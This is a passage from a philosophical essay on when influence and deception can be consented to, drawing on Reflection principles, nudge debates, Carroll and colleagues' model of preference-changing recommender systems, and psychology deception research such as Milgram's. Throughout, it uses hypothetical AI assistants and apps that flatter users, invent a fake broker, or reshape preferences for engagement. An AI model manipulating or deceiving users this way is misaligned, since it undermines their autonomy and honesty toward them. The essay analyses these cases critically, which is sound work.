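$$Cr_0(A \mid Cr_1(A) = r) = r.$$

If you learned that you will later believe $A$ to degree $r$, you should believe it to degree $r$ now. If you don't know how confident you will be, your confidence now should be the average of the levels you might reach, weighted by how likely each is. For example, someone who is equally likely to end up 90% or 30% sure of rain should be 60% sure now.

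The principle has a sensible motive. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) describes a weather forecaster who announces at six in the evening that the chance of rain is 50%. His own procedures guarantee that he will put the chance below 20% by eight the next morning, whatever data arrive overnight. The evening forecast is clearly flawed. Van Fraassen concludes that a person's present opinion should at least lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to hold.

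If Reflection held without exception, a sufficiently effective persuader would hardly need permission. Suppose the man with the savings knows that the assistant will convince him his plan is reckless. Reflection then implies that he should already think it reckless, whether the assistant is going to use figures, flattery or an invented broker.

In David Christensen's counterexample to Reflection, you learn that you are about to take LSQ, a drug that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection implies that you should now be 99% confident that you can fly, which is absurd, because taking the drug is no evidence that you can.

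*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) collects six kinds of counterexample, including one about a persuasive speaker. You are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. You also know he is so eloquent that you will be certain of whatever he reports. If he reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 10% chance that he is guessing, and half of his guesses are right. Your confidence in heads should therefore be 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95, so you can tell in advance that your future certainty will be slightly too high.

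Briggs repairs the principle by adding two conditions. You must be certain that you will learn only true things, and certain that you will respond to them by conditionalization, which means adopting the confidence that you already think such evidence would justify. Given some idealising assumptions, the repaired principle follows from the laws of probability. Few people can be certain of either condition, so Briggs also gives a version for partial trust:

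$$Cr_0(A \mid Cr_1(A) = r) = r - D_r.$$

Here $D_r$ is the amount by which you expect your later confidence to exceed what the evidence supports. For Persi it is 0.05. For the drug, if nothing you might learn bears on whether you can fly, $D_r$ is the difference between 0.99 and your present confidence, so learning that you will believe you can fly doesn't change your present confidence.

The ex ante question is therefore about the method. Suppose each of the assistant's three techniques would leave the man 90% confident that his plan is reckless. If the assistant is going to show him accurate figures and he trusts himself to weigh them, he has reason to move towards 90% now. The invented broker would give him false evidence. Flattery would give him no evidence about the company, so the belief it produced would be more like the effect of the drug. He can't decide how far to defer to his later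 confidence until he knows which technique will produce it.

True evidence can mislead him as well. An assistant could tell him true stories of ruined investors and leave out the investors who did well. He could allow for this if he knew the assistant had picked the stories, but if he expects them to sway him anyway, he is in the same position as Persi.

Van Fraassen first defended Reflection with a betting argument. A bookmaker can offer someone who violates the principle a series of bets that each look fair when she accepts them but together guarantee a loss. Briggs replies that these bets expose self-doubt rather than inconsistency, and a person may be right to doubt her future judgment. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that if we don't assume people are infallible, someone who violates Reflection but updates properly on evidence faces no sure loss. By 1995 van Fraassen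 himself no longer wanted to rely on betting arguments. Philosophers now often restrict the principle to cases in which a person gains information, because forgetting, manipulation and misinformation also change beliefs, as *Superconditioning* (2024) points out.

The repaired principle still favours the earlier self in one respect, because that self decides what counts as reasoning well. Briggs imagines an agnostic considering a doctorate at a university where all the professors are voluntarists about belief. She is 90% sure that studying there would make her believe in God. She should defer to the believer she would become if the university would make her sensitive to evidence she now overlooks, but not if it would ruin her standards of evidence, and it might do some of each. But if the university gave her good reasons to doubt conditionalization itself, Briggs's account could not accommodate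 that, because conditionalization is built into the principle.

Reflection also concerns only what a person should believe, not what they would consent to. The man may have excellent reason to trust what he would think after an evening of going through figures and still not want to spend an evening that way. Someone else might agree to hypnosis for a fear of flying without caring whether the resulting confidence is based on evidence.

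### When the values change too

Van Fraassen also describes a boy, Pierino, who thinks one block is worth three marbles but knows that in a year he will think one marble is worth three blocks. Today he will give three marbles for a block, and in a year he will give nine blocks to get three marbles back. Each trade seems fair to him when he makes it, but together they leave him with eight fewer blocks. A shopping assistant that could change a customer's tastes in this way could make money from the customer both before and after the change.

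Pierino may have no reason to adjust his values now to the ones he foresees. Adjusting a belief early makes sense when the later belief will be better informed, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* observes that changes in tastes and values often involve no comparable improvement. A 20-year-old who knows that she will hate loud music at 70 has no reason to start hating it today.

Whether the earlier or the later values should count is a practical question for anyone who designs nudges. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". The economist Robert Sugden objected that this phrase has no single meaning. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, answered by dividing the cases into three categories:

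- People have a clear preference and the nudge helps them to satisfy it. Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages.
- People know that they have a problem of self-control and the nudge helps them to overcome it. Ted wishes he had never started smoking, and he quits when the government puts graphic pictures of disease on the packets.
- People have no settled preference, or the nudge changes the one they had. If Mary's default is a cheap health plan with limited cover, she prefers that plan. If her default is an expensive plan with wide cover, she prefers that one.

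Luke and Ted approve both before and after, so we do not have to choose between their earlier and later judgments. Mary will approve whichever plan she gets. The person setting the default therefore can't use her satisfaction to decide which plan to pick, since the default produces it. Sunstein also describes Jonathan, who liked talking on his phone while driving until a set of vivid warnings put him off. Now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. He had a clear preference beforehand, and the warnings went against it.

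Sunstein concludes that in such cases we may have to ask directly what is good for people, or find out what informed people choose when they choose actively. He still thinks the test of later approval is useful for ruling out some nudges. If a cafeteria moves the salads to the front and a customer ends up eating salads she dislikes, the nudge has failed by her own judgment. But he admits that approval may be little comfort if the designers have altered the preferences behind it, and he recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother.

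In a 2018 reply, Sugden argued that Sunstein was wrong to think of a nudge as replacing one preference with another. A nudge changes the context in which a person chooses, and her preferences may have depended on context all along. Sugden takes up Sunstein's example of Thomas, who is unsure about an operation. Thomas's doctor stresses what he would lose by refusing, so he agrees and feels sure he is right. Shortly before the operation, he looks at a medical website that stresses the risks, and he may now wish he had refused. Sunstein had counted Thomas as content after the nudge, but Thomas is content only while he sees the choice as his doctor presented it.

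On this view there may be no single ex post judgment to consult. The same difficulty affects the ex ante judgment, because any question to Thomas about the operation has to describe it in some particular way, and it could also affect the informed counterfactual. Sunstein thinks that people often have underlying preferences which ignorance or bias stops them from acting on. Sugden replies that psychology does not support the idea of an inner chooser whose preferences are the same in every context. If Sugden is right, a fully informed Thomas might still say yes after one presentation of the facts and no after another.

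Thomas could more easily answer a question about the method, though. His doctor could ask whether he wants a recommendation with the reasons for one side, or both sets of risks laid out together. He can have a view on that without having one on the operation. The wording of that question might also influence him, but it would not have to present the operation as a gain or a loss.

Sunstein and Sugden agree that self-control cases like Ted's are unproblematic but disagree about how common they are. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, and 70% said yes. Sugden objected that the question covered any issue, however small, and that it began by saying many people believe they have one, which is itself a nudge. He would rather count the people who use devices that restrain them. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers were using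 a button to lock themselves out of about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one user in 900, though many of the others may have had no wish to stop. Neither figure measures how many people would welcome a nudge that someone else chose for them.

### Two days and two selves

The model by Carroll and colleagues, in which a person's reward function can change, lets us state the conflict in numbers. Suppose an app can start influencing a woman on day one, and the influence makes her a changed self from day two onward. Her original self scores an uninfluenced day 5 and an influenced day 2. Her changed self scores them 3 and 9. The totals over two days are as follows:

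| Who does the scoring | No influence | Influence | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original self, both days | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 2 = 4 | no influence |
| Changed self, both days | 3 + 3 = 6 | 9 + 9 = 18 | influence |
| Whichever self she is each day | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 9 = 11 | influence |

Nothing about the two days differs between the rows except who is judging them.

The rule that Carroll and colleagues call final reward differs slightly from the second row. It scores each course of events by the self that exists at the end of it. If the app leaves the woman alone, she is still her original self at the end, and that self gives the two days 10. Influence still scores higher, but by 18 to 10 rather than 18 to 6. It would also score higher after one day, by 9 to 5, if the self who wakes up the next morning does the scoring. The rule fails here as it did with Bob, though it appeals to people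 who think we judge best in hindsight.

Moment-by-moment scoring seems fairer, since it lets each self judge the day she lives through. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems come close to this when their developers train them to maximise engagement over time, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. But the original self is worse off under influence and then disappears, so the changed self's scores can outweigh hers. After one day, influence scores 2 and no influence scores 5. After two days, influence leads by 11 to 10, and each further day adds 9 to its total and 5 to the other, so after ten days it leads by 83 to 50. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in simple cases with two selves and no way back, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change if the changed self's average score is higher than anything the original self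 could achieve.

Making the system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help. Clickbait attracts a user immediately but makes her trust the site less later, so a system that planned only one step ahead would choose it, while one that planned further ahead might not.

Moment-by-moment scoring also adds the two selves' points together as if both used the same scale. If a point from the changed self were worth less than eight ninths of a point from the original self, the influenced total would fall below 10 and the verdict would reverse. It isn't obvious how anyone could measure the relative value of their points, and a person who has become more excitable may give higher scores to everything.

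That leaves the original self, whose scoring protects the woman here but fails in other cases. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot that learned his preferences when he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them. And if Bob, from their earlier example, is already a conspiracy theorist when the scoring starts, the best policy under this scoring is to keep him one, which they call lock-in.

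Scoring by the original self's preferences doesn't always prevent influence. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, and each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. One allows a policy only if every self the person could become likes it at least as much as being left alone. This rules out the influence in the two-day case, since the original self's total would drop from 10 to 4. Kanwal and Tran object that leaving people alone always satisfies this rule and would probably be the recommendation in most real cases. Another rule picks one self as the correct judge for everything, which resembles appealing to the person's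 informed self. It works if we pick well, but the model provides no way to choose.

Kanwal and Tran therefore accept that systems will influence people and try to limit how they do it. Besides the requirement that the final self endorse what happened, they propose a limit on inner conflict:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}.$$

$D_{\text{coh}}$ measures how far a person's immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments and values conflict with one another in situation $s_t$. The factor $\gamma$ can give later conflict less weight, and $\varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$ is the most total conflict the system may cause. This limit would catch an app that got a thrifty woman to gamble while she still wanted to save, but not one that also persuaded her to stop caring about saving. It could also count against moral growth, since a person who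 is coming to think her job is wrong may be in conflict with herself for months. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) suggests that groups with less diverse preferences may be easier to satisfy, which could give a system an incentive to make their members more alike.

The deeper problem is that cases with the same scores can call for different judgments. If the influenced days are evenings on a gambling app, which bore the woman at first and then absorb her, most people would side with her original self. If they are evenings of violin practice, which are painful at first and become the best part of her week, many would side with her later self, even though the scores are the same. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, and conclude that the formal structure of a case sometimes doesn't determine the right way to score it.

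They also acknowledge that their model leaves out something people care about. Its reward functions rate what happens but can't directly rate the change from one self to another, which is what the prior-consent test is about. The woman who gives an evening of violin practice 2 out of 10 may still ask a teacher to keep her at it, because she would like to become someone who enjoys playing. She may refuse the same pressure from a gambling app. Neither answer follows from her scoring the two days at 4 rather than 10. So accepting the original self's judgment of the method is different from letting her score everything that happens afterwards.

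### What the earlier self cannot know

Even if we ask the earlier self only about the method of influence, that self still has a great deal of power and may use it badly. A man who grew up despising his neighbours may, because of that prejudice, refuse any influence that would make him fairer. Kanwal and Tran point out that many institutions exist partly to change what people want. Schools try to teach fairness and self-control, though few seven-year-olds would have consented to their own education, and public health campaigns try to make smoking less attractive.

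The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a different difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She asks the reader to imagine having a single chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already become vampires say that it is wonderful and that no human could understand what it is like. Such an experience is transformative in two ways. It teaches you something you could not have learned without it, and it changes what you care about. Paul argues that many real decisions are like this, including the decision to have a child. If so, you can't choose in the usual way, by imagining how each option would feel and picking the one you would like best.

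This is why even an accurate description of a companion chatbot may not be enough for informed consent. Asking the friends may not help either. If the bite makes people love being vampires, the friends would all recommend it whether or not it was a good idea for the people they used to be.

Paul suggests that we can choose some experiences to discover what they are like and who we will become. Someone could consent to a year abroad for that reason, without predicting that she will enjoy it. The same reason could support trying a chatbot, but it seems a weak basis for letting a company change her in ways she can't inspect or stop, since she would be discovering a result that the company had already chosen.

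Other philosophers think Paul underestimates how well the earlier self can judge. Elizabeth Harman replied in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015) that we can learn from other people how good or bad an experience is without knowing what it is like. That seems right for many influences. A person who has never been addicted to gambling can learn enough from addicts' debts and divorces, and from former gamblers, to refuse consent to becoming addicted. Testimony helps less when the influence has also changed the witnesses' judgment, so people who have left a cult, or who have lived both with and without a technology, are more useful witnesses than contented members or users.

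Richard Pettigrew proposed another answer in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). A person can treat uncertainty about her future values like any other uncertainty, and weigh the values of her past, present and future selves together when she decides. But the result depends on how the weights are set. In the two-day case, if we take a weighted average of the two selves' totals, the result favors influence whenever the changed self gets more than a third of the weight. A persuader and the person he hopes to change could both accept this procedure and still disagree about the weights, and so about whether the influence is acceptable.

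Harman's earlier paper, *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009), concerns the most common excuse for unwelcome influence. We often reason that we should do something because we will be glad we did it. This reasoning is often fine, as when someone makes herself go for a run. But a teenage girl might want to have a baby now, although she could give a child a much better start if she waited. If she has the baby, she will love it and be glad she didn't wait, because this child would not have existed if she had. Her gladness will be reasonable, but it doesn't show that she should have the baby now.

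The example matters because the girl's later judgment need not be faulty. She has taken no drug and nobody has deceived her. Harman uses cases like this against a reflection principle for desires, which would require people to prefer now whatever they expect they will reasonably prefer later, provided they will be in no worse position to judge. A similar condition was enough to defend Reflection for beliefs. The principle for desires still fails because an event can create an attachment that makes it reasonable to be glad the event happened, even though the attachment was no reason to want the event beforehand. A lonely man may become attached to a chatbot and reasonably not want to lose it. His attachment gives the company a reason not to shut the chatbot down suddenly, but it doesn't show that the company was entitled to cultivate the attachment.

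Defenders of moral growth can use the same distinction. If the prejudiced man changes and is glad because he now sees that his neighbours deserved better, his reason was already true when he despised them. This gives his later judgment an authority that the teenage mother's gladness lacks. But the convert to a conspiracy theory will also say that he now sees what was true all along. To tell the two men apart, we have to ask whether the facts support each of them and, returning to the question of method, how each came to change his mind.

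The earlier self can therefore allow for growth without approving of its results in advance. She can agree to hear arguments she expects to reject, to spend time with people she distrusts, or to let a friend tell her when she is being unfair. She can also set conditions, such as a right to stop or a promise that nobody will lie to her. She can make these agreements without knowing what she will think at the end, which she couldn't know in the cases that interest Paul.

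But the prejudiced man may refuse all of this, and then the prior-consent test rules out trying to change him, even for his own moral improvement. This drawback is real but smaller than it looks, because his refusal covers only attempts to change him and doesn't entitle him to act on his prejudice. His neighbours can still insist on fair treatment, and a court can still fine him for denying it. An assistant could also ask him again later. Carroll and colleagues doubt that repeated asking would be enough, since a person who is locked into a view may reaffirm it each time. His answer is therefore likely to change only if something other than the assistant has changed him first.

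## Surveys of what people say they would agree to

Philosophers and modellers have mostly had to imagine what a person would have agreed to. Psychologists have long had a practical reason to ask, because many of their experiments work only on people who don't know what is going on. Researchers can't learn how passers-by react to a heart attack if the passers-by know that the man on the pavement is an actor. Clarke's *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research* cites a review of more than 1,000 articles from four leading social psychology journals between 1959 and 1979, which found that 58% of the studies involved some deception.

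Telling people the full truth about an experiment beforehand can spoil it, even when the experiment is dull. Mannucci (1977), in *Potential Subjects View Psychology Experiments*, describes how the researchers Resnick and Schwartz explained a language experiment to one group of students down to its most boring details. The researchers had trouble recruiting students for this group and getting them to turn up, and some students suspected a joke or an elaborate trick.

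Researchers can overestimate the need for secrecy. Meisel and Roth's review of research on medical consent, *Toward an Informed Discussion of Informed Consent*, mentions a study in which researchers told 15 patients that the pills they were being offered had no active ingredient. All but one agreed to take them.

### Deception that would have changed the answer

Wilson (2014), in *Counterfactual Consent and the Use of Deception in Research*, tries to separate acceptable deceptions from the rest by asking how the truth would have affected the subject's consent. A person gives what he calls counterfactual consent when two conditions hold:

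1. The person consents.
2. The person is not ignorant of any fact that would have caused them to withhold consent if they had known it.

Suppose a colleague asks Wilson for permission to put his photograph "on the website". He assumes she means the department's website and says yes, but she means a different one. If he would also have agreed to the other site, she has his counterfactual consent, but otherwise she doesn't. Either way, his consent was not informed, because he didn't know which website she meant. Counterfactual consent therefore requires less than informed consent does. Unlike hypothetical consent, it requires the person to actually say yes.

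In one experiment, a researcher in a shopping centre pretended to drop papers by accident, and the team recorded how often strangers helped to pick them up. The strangers had not agreed to anything, so Wilson's first condition fails automatically, and he judges such cases by the second alone. A deception is counterfactual-defeating if the truth would have led the subject to refuse, and counterfactual-compatible if it would not. The researcher's intentions do not affect this classification.

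Wilson prefers this to a distinction drawn by Rachel Zuraw, who argued that deceiving people about the goals of a study can respect their autonomy, whereas studying them without their knowledge does not. He imagines a woman who will take part only in cancer research. Researchers who know this tell her that their study is about cancer when it isn't. They have deceived her only about the study's goals, yet they have plainly used her. On Wilson's account, the deception is wrong because it is counterfactual-defeating.

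Whether a lie is counterfactual-compatible or counterfactual-defeating can depend on the person deceived. The invented broker would be counterfactual-compatible for a man who wants a gripping story and doesn't mind whether it is true, but counterfactual-defeating for a man who would have closed the app on learning the truth.

Wilson thinks counterfactual-defeating deception needs a stronger justification but can be acceptable, and that a study that avoids it may still be too dangerous. He also observes that the most disputed experiments are those in which it is hard to tell whether the subjects would have refused, and he takes this as a sign that the distinction is real. This is fairly weak evidence, because people might agree about how many subjects would have refused and still disagree about whether the research was worth it.

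When researchers cannot tell whether people would agree to an experiment, Wilson suggests describing it in full to a group who resemble the likely subjects and asking whether they would take part. This is more demanding than the evidence researchers usually offer. One team told participants that they were joining a review of their general health, when the team was interested only in how much they drank. The team defended this by remarking that students generally don't mind deceptive studies. Wilson's poll would have to ask about this particular study and reveal the team's interest in drinking.

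### Polling the people the experiment would use

The idea of such a poll is much older than Wilson's article. In *Anticipating Informed Consent* (1973), the psychologists Berscheid, Baron, Dermer and Libman proposed drawing a sample from the population an experiment would use. Researchers would describe the full procedure and its purpose to these people, ask whether they would be willing to take part, and use the answers to estimate the consent rate in the whole population.

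Berscheid and colleagues also asked people whether they would hypothetically consent to a stressful experiment. Meisel and Roth report that the more information people received, the more of them refused. A poll that uses a short description may therefore count people as agreeing who would refuse after a longer one. Suppose that 80% of one group agree after a short description and 60% of a similar group agree after a full one. Then at least 20% of people would agree after the short description but refuse after the full one. The true share could be higher, because some people might agree only after the full description.

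The psychologist Leonard Berkowitz discussed the proposal in a paper for the *Appendix to Belmont Report*, a collection of background papers on research ethics for the US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects. He thought that polling for every experiment would cost too much. The proposal also gives no principled way to choose a threshold for cancelling an experiment. Berkowitz asked whether researchers should cancel if 5% object, or 4%, and whether it is worse if 10% have mild doubts or if 5% object strongly.

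He agreed, though, that people from the same population as an experiment's subjects would usually judge its effects on them better than outsiders would. He suspected that members of ethics committees come to see danger everywhere because they spend so much time looking for it, so he recommended frequently replacing the subjects' representatives on these committees. In his experience, philosophers who specialised in ethics also judged misleading statements more harshly than the students who heard them. Berkowitz was defending his own profession's methods, so we should treat his impressions with some caution.

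A 1973 study that Mannucci describes gives better evidence that experts and subjects differ. Sullivan and Deiker asked 285 psychologists and 357 students about four controversial experiments, including whether they would volunteer and whether they objected to the deception or found anything else unethical. The psychologists gave the stricter answer in 18 of 20 categories. A professional's guess is therefore a poor substitute for asking the people concerned, though the students weren't necessarily right, since they may have missed risks that the psychologists recognised.

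Mannucci's study is one of the most detailed early attempts to ask people what they would agree to. She described ten experiments in plain language, focusing on what the subjects went through. Eight used controversial methods, and one was essentially harmless. In the other, Nazi doctors exposed prisoners to freezing temperatures for long periods. She included it to check her method, since the poll would be worthless if respondents approved of that experiment.

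One of the controversial experiments was Stanley Milgram's study of how far people would obey orders. Milgram told volunteers that they were helping to study how punishment affects learning, and an experimenter ordered them to give electric shocks to another volunteer, who was really an accomplice. The shocks were fake. Milgram also supervised Mannucci's dissertation, so he had an interest in how his experiment came out.

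Each participant read about six of the ten experiments. For each one, Mannucci asked about possible benefits and harms, whether the experiment was ethical, whether the participant would consent to be a subject, and whether the participant would vote to permit it. Participants also explained their answers in writing. They overwhelmingly rejected the Nazi experiment, and their ratings of the others fell into three groups:

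| Overall response | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Usually enthusiastic | conformity to a group's opinion; a game about panics; an attack on the subject's personal values |
| Divided | sensory deprivation; reaction to learning of an undesired trait; Milgram's obedience study |
| Generally condemned | a simulated plane crash; traumatic shock and learning; a traumatically conditioned response |

Two of the three popular experiments used deceptive cover stories and put their subjects under stress. Participants rarely objected to deception itself, but they minded when it trapped the subjects in a situation that was distressing for some other reason. They also favoured experiments that might teach them something about themselves.

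Mannucci's participants seemed to want self-knowledge, which complicates a common criticism of Milgram. Diana Baumrind called what his subjects learned "inflicted insight", meaning that they had discovered something unwelcome about themselves without asking to. Mannucci left open how unflattering discoveries would affect her own participants in the long run.

Her results suggest that some people would tolerate an AI system deceiving them about a minor matter. But her participants were judging scientific experiments, which eventually end and whose results might be useful to others. Accepting a false cover story in a laboratory doesn't mean accepting one from an app designed to retain customers.

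### What people weigh when nothing is at stake

If people answered these polls by weighing costs against benefits, a greater benefit should win more consent. Michaels and Oetting tested this in 1979 on 150 college students. The students looked at a list of physical and psychological procedures and marked those that they would allow in an experiment. The researchers then told them what benefit the experiment would bring and asked them to sign a consent form. They divided the students into five groups:

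- a small benefit to the student
- a large benefit to the student
- a small benefit to society
- a large benefit to society
- no stated benefit.

The benefit made no significant difference to the students' willingness, and Michaels and Oetting concluded that the students cared only about the risk or discomfort. This would be important for the prior-consent test, because it would suggest that people judge a method largely apart from what it achieves. But Meisel and Roth point out that the students had already chosen which procedures they found acceptable, so each weighed the benefit against a different set of risks, all of which they had said they could tolerate. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether a large benefit would persuade someone to accept a procedure she would otherwise refuse.

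Another study points the other way. Stanley and colleagues described hypothetical experiments to 65 psychiatric and medical patients. About three quarters agreed to experiments with low risk and high benefit, about 45% to one with moderate risk and high benefit, and only a quarter to a third to experiments with high risk and low benefit. The drop from three quarters to 45% shows that risk mattered, since the benefit was high in both cases. These figures don't show how much the benefit mattered, because the only low-benefit experiments also had the highest risk.

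People may also answer differently when the choice is real. In one study that Meisel and Roth review, 100 people imagined a man with a suspected brain tumour who had to decide whether to undergo a risky X-ray of the blood vessels in his head. Half would have refused because of one complication or another. In another study, all 100 patients who needed an examination with a tube through the mouth agreed to it, though 34% said full disclosure had made them more apprehensive. The procedures differed, so the comparison is rough. Meisel and Roth suggest that people who are not ill may find it easier to say they would refuse.

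The same could be true of persuasion. Someone who feels calm about money may reject any emotional appeal about investments. If she is later about to lose her savings, she may welcome anything that stops her. A survey of calm people would miss that later answer, though we can't assume it is more honest, since fear may have distorted it.

### Being glad afterwards

Milgram defended his experiments by asking his subjects afterward how they felt about them. Wilson reports that 83.7% said they were glad to have taken part. This is much more reassuring than the divided response Mannucci got when she described the experiment to people who had not been through it, but the two results measure different things.

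In a prior poll, researchers ask people whether they would agree to an experiment if they knew what it involved. Milgram asked his subjects afterwards whether they were glad to have taken part. A subject might be glad because he learned something about obedience, yet know that he would have refused if told the truth. Another might have agreed with full knowledge and later regretted it. So we can't infer how many of Milgram's subjects would have consented from how many were glad, just as we can't infer whether the teenage mother in Harman's example should have had a baby from the fact that she is glad she did.

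There are two other reasons to be careful with the figure, both of which Mannucci mentions. Some critics thought Milgram's subjects were telling him what he wanted to hear. Others thought the subjects had talked themselves into approving of something unpleasant because they had already done it. Neither objection shows that the subjects were insincere, but either would explain a high figure even if many of them would have refused beforehand.

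Wilson suggests that a better question to ask subjects at the end of an experiment is whether they would have agreed to take part if they had known the relevant facts. The question still comes too late to protect the people who answer it, and Wilson worries that people whom researchers have just deceived may not judge well or answer candidly. He thinks their answers would be more useful for deciding whether to run similar studies in future.

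Before his experiments, Milgram asked some people what they would do in them, rather than whether they would agree to take part. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, most were sure they would stop soon after the learner first showed pain, and forty psychiatrists agreed with that prediction. In the experiment, more than 60% of the men obeyed to the end.

Polls of prior consent have a problem when people may be wrong about how they would behave. Berkowitz reports that when another psychologist, Freedman, described Milgram's obedience procedure to his students, none of them said they would give the severest shocks. A woman who reads about the study might agree to take part because she is confident that she would stop at the first cry. She would then be agreeing to a version of the experiment in which she behaves well. To describe the experiment fully, the researchers would have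 to tell her that most people like her continue giving shocks, and she would have to believe that this applied to her.

A user may agree to let an assistant flatter her because she thinks flattery doesn't work on her. If it does, she has misjudged both flattery and herself. A fair description of flattery would tell her how it changes people, including those who expected to resist it.

### Agreeing to deception in general terms

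A poll only predicts whether subjects would consent. Researchers can get actual consent without ruining the experiment by asking each subject for general prior consent to being deceived.

Herrera (2001), in *Ethics, Deception, and ‘Those Milgram Experiments’*, proposes that psychologists tell subjects that they are deliberately withholding or even misrepresenting details of the study. In Herrera's view, a subject who understands this and agrees has kept her autonomy, much like a patient who agrees to an anaesthetic. Both give up some control for a goal they share. People in drug trials already do something similar when they accept that they may receive a placebo and that the staff will conceal this from them.

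Herrera goes too far in adding that deception as such no longer takes place once people waive their right to complete information. A subject's agreement may mean that the researcher has not wronged her, but she may still end up believing a false statement because the researcher meant her to.

General prior consent also has practical limits. Wilson notes that a warning may make subjects suspicious and change how they behave, and that researchers cannot warn a stranger in a shopping centre without revealing the experiment. The researchers in the Reddit experiment, however, could have asked the forum's members for general consent.

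The greater danger is that the agreement will be too vague to mean anything. A company could ask the man with the savings to accept any of the following:

- "We may personalise your experience."
- "We may use methods of persuasion that you will not notice."
- "We may tell you stories by people who do not exist if we think you are about to lose money."
- "On Tuesday our assistant will pose as a retired broker."

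The first would rule out hardly anything, so we would learn almost nothing about what he accepts if he agreed to it. The second also rules out very little, since it would cover both reordering a menu and an elaborate fraud. He would learn from the third that the assistant may lie, what it may lie about and when, without losing the surprise. The last would defeat the purpose. A reasonable check is to ask him to name something the company might want to do that his agreement would rule out. If he can't, he has expressed trust in the company without consenting to a particular kind of influence.

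People may give that sort of trust easily. Meisel and Roth describe a trial of blood pressure medication in which researchers asked 39 participants whether they would have joined without the information they were given about it. Seven said probably and 23 said definitely. The researchers thought confidence in the doctor and nurse mattered more to most participants than understanding what they had been told. An AI company could also collect millions of general agreements that rest more on trust than on understanding.

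The research ethicists David Wendler and Franklin Miller set out conditions that give such an agreement more content, in an approach known as authorised deception. As Wilson summarises it, subjects must agree in advance to being deceived, and researchers must explain the full deception afterwards. Researchers also may not deceive subjects about anything that would affect their willingness to take part, including risks and potential benefits. Subjects therefore agree only to deceptions that wouldn't have changed their minds. This protects them, but someone, usually the researcher, has to judge which deceptions those are. A poll of similar people could provide an independent check.

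Other writers have suggested letting subjects set limits. Mannucci drafted a consent form with separate clauses, so that a person could agree to stress but reject deception, or the reverse. In another paper for the National Commission, the sociologist Albert Reiss argued that if a subject asks directly whether a study involves deception, the researcher must answer truthfully. A person who had agreed to some uncertainty could then end it by asking. An AI assistant could follow Reiss's rule more easily than it could use Mannucci's form, since users talk to it anyway. But under that rule, the invented broker would have to admit that he was invented if the man asked.

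In 1978 the philosopher Alan Soble proposed that subjects could consent to deception in general and choose a proxy, a friend or relative who learns the details and can refuse on their behalf. Clarke's related idea leaves the decision with the subject. He imagines asking a trusted aunt, Mabel, about an experiment. She hears everything, including the deception, and advises him whether to take part without revealing the deception. Clarke calls this indirect consent and compares it to buying an unfamiliar food because a reliable agency has approved it.

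Indirect consent differs from general prior consent because somebody on the subject's side knows exactly what will happen. Clarke accepts that many people have no one like Aunt Mabel. He suggests that an independent institution could instead advise that an experiment was unsuitable for people with certain personality types. Such an institution could not know each person as well as an aunt does, but it could give people a better reason to agree than a company's own assurance. He sees no realistic way to use the method outside the laboratory, because subjects there don't know there is anything to ask about.

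### Approving of a nudge for everybody

Surveys about nudges have usually asked the broader question of whether the public approves of a policy. In *Do People Like Nudges?* (2016), a nationally representative survey of Americans, Sunstein found large majorities in favour of measures that governments had adopted or seriously considered. For example, 87% approved of calorie labels in chain restaurants and 74% approved of graphic warnings on cigarette packets. For automatic enrolment in savings plans, 80% approved of the government encouraging large employers to do it, and 71% approved of the government requiring it.

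Most respondents opposed two other defaults, under which a state would assume that people wanted to register as Democrats or to give money to a charity unless they said otherwise. Most also opposed subliminal advertisements in cinemas against smoking and overeating. The cinema case is the most useful here because respondents who accepted other measures against smoking rejected this one, so they seem to have objected to the method. The objection to the party default probably has more to do with which party it would benefit.

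None of these answers is consent, because approving of a policy is different from agreeing to be influenced oneself. A man who has never smoked may approve of graphic warnings because he wants other people to quit. The warnings are hardly aimed at him, so he gives up nothing by approving. A smoker who wants to quit might ask a friend to send her such pictures every morning and still think that the government should not print them on packets. Mannucci allowed for this difference by asking separately whether people would permit an experiment and whether they would take part in it, and she examined how often the two answers differed.

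Felsen, Castelo and Reiner came closer to asking people about themselves. In *Decisional Enhancement and Autonomy* (2013), they asked respondents to imagine choosing between an option that included a programme to improve their decisions and a neutral option. Some respondents read that the programme worked through conscious thought and others that it worked unconsciously, but the descriptions were otherwise the same. Overall, people preferred the conscious kind, though this depended somewhat on the situation. Other researchers have asked people for consent to a real nudge and then nudged everyone, including those who refused.

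### The people who would have said no

Clarke objects that a poll like the one Berscheid and colleagues proposed can represent only the people who answer it, even if it asks them about themselves. However well researchers choose the sample, some subjects will differ from it, and they may be the ones whom the experiment hurts most. He adds that autonomy means authoring one's own actions, which nobody can do for someone else.

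A little arithmetic shows how often the problem would arise. Suppose that a poll correctly finds that 95% of people would agree to an experiment, and that the researchers then recruit 40 people at random. They should expect two of them to be people who would have refused. The chance that there are none is

$$0.95^{40} \approx 0.13.$$

About seven times out of eight, the group would include at least one person who would have said no. A company that used the same technique on a million users would use it on about 50,000 such people.

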